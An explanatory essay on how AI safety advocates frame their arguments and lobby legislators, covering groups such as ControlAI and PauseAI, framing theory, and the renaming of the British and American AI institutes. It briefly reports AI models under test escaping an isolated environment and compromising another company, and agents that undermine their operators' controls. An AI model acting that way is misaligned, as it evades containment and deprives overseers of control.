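# How AI Safety Advocates Frame Their Case and Seek Access to Policymakers and the Public

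## The advocates, their audiences and the choices they face

AI safety advocates try to change government policy, company conduct or public opinion to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They include researchers, lawyers, former political staff and protesters. They broadly agree on the harms they are worried about, but disagree about what governments should do and how forcefully to press for it.

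Some of these harms come from misuse, where people or states use capable AI systems to do great damage. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of a deadly engineered pandemic and AI-enabled authoritarianism. Others come from loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. In a speech quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, said superintelligent AI would be capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many advocates believe that humanity might not survive losing control of it, and this fear of extinction separates them from most people who campaign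 about AI and jobs, copyright or privacy.

Researchers dispute how likely any of this is. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by the protest group, cites the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for a 10% or greater chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yet the group conceded in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) that that year's models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. Its argument was about the speed of development and the habits companies form early. In July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it gave advocates a small, concrete example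 of the kind of failure they had described.

### Who the advocates are and whom they address

Research and policy institutes supply arguments, forecasts and draft rules. One of the oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*, MIRI has proposed a draft international agreement modeled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

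Other groups specialise in talking to officeholders. ControlAI, a non-profit that began in Britain and now also works in Canada, Germany and the United States, briefs legislators one at a time. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, concentrates on ministries and international bodies, mostly through private memos. Some organisations also help write bills. Encode AI, a youth-led group, and the Secure AI Project both co-sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI developer transparency.

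Protest groups work in public. PauseAI wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI until developers can show that it is safe, and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence altogether. Newer groups have a wider set of grievances. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on 20 October it organised rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. At the San Francisco rally, KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters, some with signs about data centres' water use. Water use is a different worry from extinction, but the marchers' demand for a freeze on AI development is close to PauseAI's.

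Finally, some advocates work inside the institutions that others lobby. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes safety researchers at the companies that build the most capable models, and government officials who can influence legislation. Some also speak in public. In September 2026, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, endorsed a bill that would ban superintelligence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported.

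The audience depends on who makes the decision and whom that person listens to. An elected official has to weigh the demands of constituents, party leaders, donors and organised groups. A company has employees, investors and customers, any of whom may be easier to reach than its chief executive. In France the executive mostly decides AI policy, so a campaign that briefed every member of parliament could miss the few advisers who matter. Advocates sometimes approach law officers too. According to 80,000 Hours, when OpenAI sought to change from a non-profit to a for-profit company, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a litigation group, worked to brief the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who eventually imposed several controls and safeguards.

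### From closed doors to open conflict

For years, experts did most of this work out of public view, in what Transformer calls an "inside game". Two public letters in 2023, one asking for a pause in the training of the largest models and one naming extinction as a risk, brought the subject to a general audience. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, Britain set up an institute to test models, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with testing and transparency requirements that advocates had championed. President Trump later rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay parts of its Act. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend supporting candidates who favour the industry and opposing those who do not. Activists held hunger strikes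 outside AI companies that year. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, bills to ban superintelligence came before legislatures in London and Washington that September. In mid-November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's offices to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, and demonstrators later protested outside Anthropic after its stock market flotation. According to Africanews' *US* (2026), some of their signs called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade their own intelligence without human intervention.

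The companies are only partly on the other side of this conflict. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with Trump over calls for more government oversight, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for "robust safeguards" and a new regulatory regime under American leadership. Business lobbying is common. Andrews and Edwards (2004), in a review of research on advocacy organisations, cite a count in which 38% of the interest groups based in Washington came from the for-profit sector. But it is unusual for an industry to lobby for restraints on itself, and observers interpret this in opposite ways. A chief executive may sincerely fear the technology and want a rule that binds competitors too, since a company that slows down alone loses ground. But a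 company can also call for regulation in general while resisting specific proposals. Major developers fought over the definitions and scope of SB 53 until the final hours. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, draws the lesson from climate campaigning that advocates should neither trust industry nor let it set the narrative.

Motives are hard to observe, so conduct is a better test of who is an advocate. A company that backs a specific measure that would bind it is acting as an advocate on that measure, whatever its reasons. A general appeal for guardrails is much weaker evidence. Employees who endorse a bill in their own names, as Cerón Uribe did, are also advocates, but they do not commit their employers.

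### Demand, stance and channel

Once advocates have picked an audience, they have three further choices to make.

The demand can be incremental or transformative. An incremental demand adds a duty or a check, such as publishing safety tests, without changing an institution's basic goals or powers. A transformative demand would change them. A ban on superintelligence is transformative because it would forbid companies to build what some of them are openly trying to build.

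Advocates can take a cooperative stance toward an institution, treating it as a partner they can persuade. They can also confront it publicly as an opponent or a wrongdoer, even over a very small matter.

Advocates can use an insider strategy, in which they contact decision-makers directly or take jobs among them. They can also use an outsider strategy, in which they mobilise the public, the press or voters to put pressure on decision-makers.

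Advocates who work privately with lawmakers can still speak bluntly and ask for a great deal, contrary to the stereotype that insiders are quiet and modest while protesters are loud and demanding. ControlAI works largely through private meetings with parliamentarians, whom its staff approach without an introduction, yet its demands are among the largest. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that Sobel introduced, which would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, curtail its precursors, create criminal offences with possible prison terms and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The group is courteous but direct with lawmakers, and Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that it informs them "without mincing words".

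ControlAI's case complicates the categories a little, because a single campaign can put demands of different sizes to the same people. The statement it asks British parliamentarians to sign is much milder than its bill. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) reproduces the statement, whose signatories warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but ask only that Britain deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A campaign's stance can also depend on whom it is talking about. ControlAI is cooperative towards parliament, but Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads its campaign for recognition of the threat, is much harsher about the AI companies, which she accuses of racing towards superintelligence while admitting the danger.

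PauseAI's protest in London on 30 June 2025 combined confrontational tactics with incremental demands. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had signed commitments to test its models and to be open about who took part in the testing. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and about a month later it published a short one that PauseAI thought inadequate. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone pre-release testing, so the dispute was mainly over disclosure. PauseAI's supporters gathered outside the company's office and accused it of breaking its word. They asked only for a clear definition of when a model counts as deployed, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of the government agencies and outside testers involved. PauseAI's ultimate goal remained a moratorium, and Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told the Islington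 Tribune (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*) that the group would keep pushing for regulation.

Two months later, Google DeepMind received the same three demands, word for word, in a letter to Hassabis signed by parliamentarians. Its tone was still accusing. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives, and the group's page lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties.

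Distinguishing between these choices matters most when a campaign fails. If legislators ignore a rally for a ban, the reason may be the demand for a ban, the accusing tone or the use of a rally, and each would call for a different remedy. Campaigns seldom change only one of the three at a time, so much of the confident advice about strategy relies on comparisons that cannot separate their effects.

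### What counts as influence

Advocates also need a way to tell whether their efforts work. Access means regular opportunities to put a case to decision-makers. It is useful, but an advocate has influenced policy only if the agenda, legal text, vote or enforcement would have been different without them.

The process usually starts with attention, when decision-makers learn of a problem and show that they take it seriously. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), an outside assessment, records that by May 2026 ControlAI reported 125 signatories to its British statement. Attention alone does not change policy. The agenda changes when an institution gives the matter formal time, as in the two House of Lords debates that followed ControlAI's outreach. The next stage is text, the wording of a bill, an amendment or an official document. Passage is the vote or signature that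 gives the text force. Enforcement follows, when an authority makes companies comply or lets the matter drop.

An advocate can succeed at one stage and get no further. ControlAI wrote the first version of Sobel's bill, but Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law without government support. A gain at one stage can also mean a loss at another. The predecessor of SB 53 would have required safety testing before release and assigned liability for certain harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, then dropped a requirement for outside audits, among other things, to keep SB 53 moving, and Newsom signed that bill in September 2025. Even an adopted policy can be undone, as Biden's executive order was.

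It is hard to show that an outcome "would not have happened without the advocate", as the definition requires. Kolb explains in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars of social movements struggle to establish political effects because interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties all act on the same decision at the same time. Several advocacy organisations may also work on one bill and each claim part of the credit, and outside observers have little to check those claims against. The fact that two debates followed a briefing campaign is useful evidence, but it does not establish that the campaign caused them, particularly since AI was constantly in the news at the time.

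### Acceptance, new advantages and co-optation

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson offered another way to judge a protest group's results. He asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people won some of the new advantages the group had sought.

The two answers combine into four outcomes. Gamson called it a full response when a group wins both acceptance and new advantages, collapse when it wins neither, preemption when it wins new advantages without acceptance, and co-optation when it wins acceptance without new advantages. Co-optation now also refers to language, so an institution can co-opt advocates by taking them in or by adopting their vocabulary without granting what they asked for. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) lists co-optation,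 repression, failure and success among the reasons movements decline.

AI safety advocates call one version of this "safetywashing", where a company points to its safety staff while building more powerful models as fast as before. Whether that is co-optation depends on what the advocates wanted. Safety researchers inside the leading companies have won significant computing power for work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. That is a new advantage for advocates who wanted more research, but it doesn't meet the demand of those who wanted the companies to stop, and it may improve the companies' reputations. The Seoul commitments are similarly hard to judge, because Google accepted the advocates' language of testing and transparency but, according to PauseAI, did not follow through.

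Allies in office can also make it harder to tell whether advocates have succeeded. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would be serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with accompanying guardrails. A government could make the investment and formally recognize the threat but postpone the guardrails, in which case ControlAI would have been heard at the highest level but developers would face no new limits.

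Co-optation is hard to recognize while it is happening because insiders often spend months making themselves useful to officials before they ask for anything difficult. During those months they have gained acceptance but no new advantages, so from outside, work that will succeed later looks the same as work that has already failed. An advocate can guard against this by deciding beforehand what change to expect in the agenda, policy text, votes or enforcement, and by what date.

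## What a frame is and why some frames are accepted

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that identifies the problem, who or what causes it, and what should be done. For example, one observer could describe the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as poor computer security, which suggests better containment. Another could describe it as evidence that developers cannot control what they build, which suggests halting development.

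According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a communicator frames a situation by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). Salience usually means the weight people give a whole issue compared with others, but Entman applied the term to single pieces of information. Repetition and familiar symbols help make information more salient, although people can miss an often-repeated point that doesn't fit their existing ideas and remember a passing remark that does.

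According to Entman, people use frames to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news coverage of foreign affairs. Journalists presented a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four.

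Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 lives saved. Of the participants, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

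A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American political leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Entman writes that journalists reported this argument, but hardly anyone in it proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Supporters of negotiation therefore got little publicity and won few adherents, so leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Similarly, a debate over whether to require AI safety tests this year or next could exclude the option of halting development.

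### Diagnosis, remedy and reason to act

Sociologists of social movements also study how activists turn agreement into action. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the research, divides the work into three tasks: diagnosing a problem, proposing a remedy and giving people a reason to act.

Activists who agree on a problem often disagree about the diagnosis. Benford found that different peace groups in the 1980s blamed the nuclear threat on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, the United States or the Soviet Union. The diagnosis matters because it narrows the remedies that seem reasonable. Inspecting AI companies may be enough if their carelessness causes the danger, but if competition causes it, one company's good conduct won't remove it, and an agreement among competitors makes more sense.

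The remedy is one of the main things groups in the same movement disagree about. Among American opponents of the death penalty, one wing campaigned for abolition while another tried to save individual clients in court. A movement's opponents also influence the remedy it proposes, because activists have to answer their attacks. Chinese students in 1989 correctly expected the state to call them counter-revolutionary, so they presented their demands as reforms and appealed to traditions of community devotion and self-sacrifice.

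For the third task, Benford identified four kinds of reasons to act that nuclear disarmament activists gave one another: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and taking part was a duty. The more activists stressed how severe and urgent the danger was, the less they felt able to do anything about it, and they kept going by appealing to duty. AI safety advocates who warn of extinction could make their own supporters feel similarly powerless.

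### Four ways of aligning a frame

Activists also have to connect their frame with what potential supporters already think. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) describes four ways to do this, based mainly on field research on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. It argues that nobody takes part in a movement without some such alignment. The theory is about participation, so the same techniques may not persuade legislators.

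Bridging connects groups that have compatible frames but no organisational link. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund used it to bring in peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. Amplification clarifies or strengthens a value the audience already holds. Any cause can use it. White separatists, for instance, talked of love, pride and heritage to soften the stigma of white supremacy.

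In frame extension, a movement takes up issues outside its main concern because potential supporters care about them. Benford and Snow report that this has caused disputes over ideological purity and turf, and that members of the nineteenth-century American labour movement extended its frame in directions its leaders disliked. Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective attempted this by using FBI statistics and social science research to challenge myths about rape.

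The wording and the demand can change. Suppose an AI safety group starts with the claim, "Developers cannot reliably control their most capable AI systems, so independent testers should examine each one before release."

| Process | Audience | New wording | New demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Security engineers who already want outsiders to test critical software | "Test whether attackers can get in, and whether the AI can get out." | Independent tests for both dangers before release |
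| Amplification | Voters who believe nobody should gamble with other people's lives | "No company should risk your family's life without permission." | A licence before release, which a regulator can refuse |
| Extension | Trade unionists worried about jobs | "No company should release AI that could escape its control or replace a workforce overnight." | A licence, plus advance notice to affected workers |
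| Transformation | People who think enough testing can make any AI system safe | "Superintelligence is not a product, because nobody could recall it." | A ban on developing superintelligence |

Bridging gains the group allies but barely changes its demand. Amplification changes the demand more, because the word "permission" implies that somebody can refuse it. A group that used this slogan but asked only for published test results would sound confused. After extension, the group could be offered a deal that includes the notice for workers but drops the licence. The organisers of the October 2026 rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters could face a similar problem, since some marchers cared about data centres' water use.

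The audience has to give up a belief only in the last row, where the demand changes from conditions on release to a ban on development. A group doesn't have to use the four processes in this order, and it could just as well amplify a value to support a smaller request.

### What resonance depends on

Resonance is how well a frame fits what its audience already believes, values and has experienced. Benford and Snow attribute it to how credible the frame is and how much it matters to the audience.

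A frame's credibility depends partly on whether the movement's actions match its words. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed non-violence but used tactics that broke with the non-violent tradition, which limited its support. The audience also needs something it can accept as evidence. That evidence need not be sound. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult, for example, killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft was travelling behind a comet. But a movement whose evidence convinces only a small circle will have trouble growing. The Hugging Face break-in gave AI safety advocates an event that audiences could accept as evidence.

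Whether an audience accepts a frame also depends on who presents it. Peace groups in the 1980s had former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, speak at their events. AI researchers who warn about their own field may also seem more credible because they work in it, although an audience that distrusts the industry could trust them less for the same reason.

A credible frame can still seem unimportant. People are more likely to respond if it touches values central to their lives and matches their everyday experience. In the Czech Republic in the 1990s, many women rejected talk of women's equality because the communist state had imposed paid work on top of their work at home, which left them exhausted. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so advocates who warn of it start at a disadvantage. People are also more likely to respond to a frame that fits the stories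 people tell about their own culture.

Benford and Snow offered most of these relationships as hypotheses. For example, they found no direct test of how much centrality to people's values contributes to successful mobilisation. The list can help an advocate spot weaknesses in a message, but not determine which of two messages will be more successful.

### Telling resonance from success

A more serious problem with much of the research is that scholars study a movement that succeeded, find that its frame fitted the surrounding culture, and conclude that resonance produced the success. If the movement had failed, the same scholars could have said that its frame didn't resonate. Resonance can't explain an outcome if the outcome is the only evidence for it. Benford and Snow acknowledged that studies of contests between movements and their opponents often amounted to the tautology that the winners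 had used the most resonant frames. Benford (1997) had already called for systematic empirical studies in the field he helped to found.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure the fit between frames directly. *Protesters On Message* (Ketelaars, 2015) compared the frames of demonstrators with those of movement organisations and the mass media, which doesn't depend on whether the protesters won. Experiments on AI messages go further by randomly assigning the wording, although they usually measure opinion, not policy.

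In *Resonance and Radicalism*, Ferree (2003) looked for evidence of resonance in legal institutions. She used the term "discursive opportunity structure" for the ways of thinking, anchored in court decisions, constitutions and laws, that make some ideas more politically acceptable than others. A frame is radical if it contradicts those ways of thinking and resonant if it agrees with them, though a resonant frame can still lose.

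Ferree tested the idea on abortion debates in the United States and Germany. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the US Supreme Court based abortion rights on individual privacy. In 1975 the West German constitutional court struck down a law permitting abortion in the first trimester, ruling that the state had to protect the foetus. It accepted, however, that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy could sometimes be intolerable. Arguments from individual choice should therefore have resonated in the United States and arguments from protection in Germany. Feminists in both countries had used both kinds of argument. West German campaigners in the early 1970s said "my belly belongs to me", and some American feminists argued for protection when they campaigned against pornography.

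Her data came from 2,618 articles published between 1970 and 1994 in two American and two German newspapers. Coders recorded each speaker's arguments, and Ferree analysed the 2,260 American and 1,129 German speakers who made an argument about abortion and either supported abortion rights or were neutral. She also used interviews with 14 American and 11 German organisations. The results matched the court decisions. In Germany, speakers who stressed women's victimisation and their natural connection to the foetus became accepted as realistic feminists, while those who wanted to remove the stigma from abortion became marginal. The reverse happened in the United States.

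This is better than judging a frame by its success, because Ferree could establish the frame's fit from legal texts and compare the same arguments in two countries. But the countries also differed in their parties and welfare systems, which could have influenced what feminists said. And a speaker who gets into the newspapers has won attention but may not have changed any law.

### Why advocates choose a frame that resonates less

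Some campaigners knowingly use unpopular arguments. Ferree thinks this can be reasonable, because a frame that fits existing institutions may also exclude the people those institutions exclude.

The frames that succeeded in the American and German abortion debates each left out part of what feminists meant by autonomy. American feminists who argued from privacy could tell the state to stay out of a woman's decision, but they had a weaker case for making it pay for an abortion. In 1977 the Supreme Court expressed sympathy for poor women who wanted abortions but said the Constitution didn't offer a remedy for every social and economic problem. German feminists who argued from protection could claim help from the state more easily, and the law eventually promised to fund abortions for women on welfare and to give kindergartens more support. But the same law still defined abortion as a crime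 and required counselling that favoured continuing the pregnancy.

Campaigners who insist on what the next law leaves out may lose influence over that law and give opponents material to attack the whole movement. They hope to change the terms of debate so that a later law can include what was left out. Ferree's comparison is good evidence that resonant frames have drawbacks, but it does not show that radical speakers usually succeed in changing the debate this way.

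AI safety advocates with different aims face a similar choice. In the invented example above, a demand for tests before release fits the familiar idea that dangerous products need inspection. An advocate who thinks no test could show superintelligence to be safe has reason to reject that frame, even if it would help a bill to pass, because a developer could then present a passed test as permission to continue. Another advocate might accept the bill because it would reduce nearer dangers and create a regulator whose powers parliament could later expand. They disagree partly about whether a modest law makes a stronger one more or less likely, and better wording cannot resolve that disagreement.

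### Did framing change policy?

By 2000 researchers had often suggested that framing helped movements reach their goals, but Benford and Snow knew of only one systematic study of how much it contributed. That study, Cress and Snow (2000), examined 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. It compared their internal strength, tactics, political surroundings and frames to find which combinations led to each of four types of outcome.

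They found six such combinations. A robust diagnosis, a robust remedy or both appeared in more of them than any other condition, and no other condition appeared in more than three. This suggests that saying clearly what was wrong and what should be done helped homeless organisations, but usually alongside other advantages. Fifteen organisations are too few to show how much framing contributed on its own, and Benford and Snow wrote that a single study could not settle the question for movements in general. Snow co-wrote both the study and the review.

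McCammon and colleagues (2007) studied American women's campaigns for the right to sit on juries, which many states still denied them after they had won the vote. The researchers linked the campaigns' legal victories to arguments that drew on the legal and cultural ideas of the time. As in Ferree's work, a frame can be judged against the surrounding discourse, independently of its result. It is still hard to rule out that lawmakers were becoming more sympathetic for other reasons and that activists chose their arguments accordingly. Research on the arguments lobbyists use with officials has the same problem.

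Power and money can also decide which frame a movement adopts. A study by Valocchi, which Benford and Snow summarise, found that an emphasis on rights prevailed inside the American civil rights movement because of who controlled funding, which organisations political elites favoured and which they repressed. That emphasis is often cited instead as an example of a frame that suited its culture.

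## Framing AI safety in terms institutions already accept

Many advocates who talk to officials use an accommodating frame, which means they present a demand as serving a goal the officials already hold. Common goals in AI policy include national security, staying ahead of China, public trust in new technology, and sound technical standards.

### Four borrowed goals

Governments already accept that they must protect citizens from attack, and they have ministries, laboratories and budgets for it. An appeal to this duty can support a large or small proposal. ControlAI makes this appeal when it briefs members of the US Congress on the "national security risks" of superintelligence and asks for a worldwide ban. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used the same security frame in February 2025 for something much smaller, a government institute that tests AI models.

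Competition with China is mainly an American concern. The US government has restricted exports of the advanced chips needed to train large models so that rivals cannot easily get them. Opponents of regulation also cite this competition, and the president has sided with them.

A different argument, aimed at officials who want businesses to adopt AI quickly, is that people will not use a technology they fear, so safeguards should help it spread. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said Britain could not prosper from AI unless it reduced the risks. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar case to American lawmakers. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him as saying that "innovation and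 security must go hand in hand". Carson wanted Congress to give the government's AI testers enough resources and authority.

Technical standards appeal to officials who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because those officials can still agree to measure the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It objected that safety claims still rely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. Calls for "evidence-based" policy can support the same demand for independent evaluation, but they can also delay a rule if its opponents insist on evidence that nobody has gathered yet.

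### The case for accommodation

The argument for using these frames has three premises: officials act on goals they already hold, safety measures can serve those goals, and a partial measure adopted now is better than a full one that officials reject.

Evidence from American states offers some support for the claim about officials' goals. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports by 18 state committees on AI and records why each state set up its committee. Fifteen reports gave responsible governance as a reason, 11 gave economic growth and 10 gave better government services. But goals can change, and advocates who appeal only to officials' existing goals give up the chance to change them. An official who already shares the advocate's goal might also have acted without any prompting, in which case the advocate had no influence on the decision.

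A defender of accommodation can argue that officials often share advocates' goals but lack information. A minister doesn't need persuading that chemical weapons are bad, but may not know that an AI model could help a novice make one. This argument is much weaker when officials know about a danger and have decided that something else matters more.

Only some safety measures serve an official's goals. Protecting a model from theft helps the company that built it and the government that wants to keep it from rivals. Delaying its release by six months is simply a disadvantage to anyone who wants to be first. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) quotes him as an example of a debate in which people assume that safety and innovation must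 be traded off against each other. The paper attributes this impasse to a mistaken idea of what AI is, but a better idea would not remove the disadvantage of a six-month delay. Advocates can reply that a serious accident would set the industry back by more than six months, but this will persuade only officials who think an accident is likely.

A legislature that refuses a strong law this year may pass one two years later, after an accident. Passing a weak law now could make that less likely by allowing politicians to treat the problem as solved. But the danger may arrive within those two years, and a government with trained testers can respond to an accident faster than one that has to start hiring. The case for a partial measure therefore depends largely on whether an institution that has accepted a modest role can keep its staff and expand its work. That question arose in Britain and the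 United States in 2025, when both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

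Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true if bias was never a large part of that work. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start, and Kyle told parliament much the same in a written statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) republishes. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* was less reassuring. Its reporter understood safety to be broader than security because it also covers misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

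The announcement listed only dangers that come from people misusing AI and left out loss of control. That risk reappeared ten days later in a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain must not ignore them. He added that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

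The AI Security Institute survived and has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, a description broad enough to include loss of control.

The government was slower to regulate. Before the renaming, ministers had promised in a statement published by the UK Parliament to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI and to strengthen the institute's role. Officials did not mention those requirements when they announced the new name, and ControlAI still asks parliamentarians to sign a statement calling on Britain to deliver them. The new name may not have caused the delay, since governments put off laws for many reasons. Because ministers chose the name themselves, the British case is evidence about what happens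 to safety research under a security frame, but not about whether advocates who use that frame are more successful.

### The American centre

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". An advocate who had defended the old institute to him on security grounds would have been using the kind of argument he suspected of being a cover for censorship and regulation.

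The centre kept the job of testing models. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that did not include loss of control. The department also told it to assess rival countries' AI systems, secure American dominance of international AI standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

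Carson welcomed the decision because he thought the institute's core mission would continue under the new name. In an opinion article the following month, Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable, and toward innovation, speed and global competition.

The centre's later work partly supports Carson. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, when the models recognised that the information could have harmful uses, they still answered in most cases.

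Loss of control also returned to the centre's work, described in different terms. That autumn the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The agencies advised developers to watch for such behaviour, shut it down, confirm that they had contained the agent before it resumed work, and notify the government. Many advocates would recognise this as a response to loss of control.

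Carson's call for resources and authority was much less successful. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House wanted the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politicians would alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hoped closer contact with President Trump would bring it more attention and money. Some members of Congress wanted to make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee had advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise its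 funding.

The name change may have saved the centre's testing, since an administration hostile to regulation might have closed an institute with "safety" in its title. But it did not protect the centre's leadership or its public reports, and it came with a duty to oppose rules abroad that some advocates may want.

### The race with China

People who appeal to the race with China usually claim that the country that leads in AI will gain a great advantage, and that this country must not be China. Supporters of chip export controls conclude that the United States should keep China from getting advanced chips. Safety advocates may also support the controls because a longer American lead could give developers time to be careful, but a lead doesn't guarantee that they will use the time that way. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that American chip controls coexist with domestic safety rules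 that fail to reduce catastrophic risks from the same capabilities.

Officials can also use the goal of American leadership to justify selling chips abroad. The US Department of Commerce authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, arguing that the sales would "promote continued American AI dominance". Officials who want to protect the American lead can withhold chips from a rival or supply them to friendly countries, and a safety advocate might welcome only the first approach.

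Trump has mostly used American leadership as an argument against regulation. In the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he linked AI leadership to American security and dominance and accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry". In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributed the country's lead partly to a refusal to burden innovators with regulation. According to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, he has argued that the industry must stay unregulated so that the United States keeps its lead over China.

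When AI is framed as a race with China, the rival is the danger and getting ahead is the remedy. Anyone who proposes a safety rule in those terms has to show that it won't slow American companies down. An advocate who wants a slowdown can't make that case unless China slows down as well.

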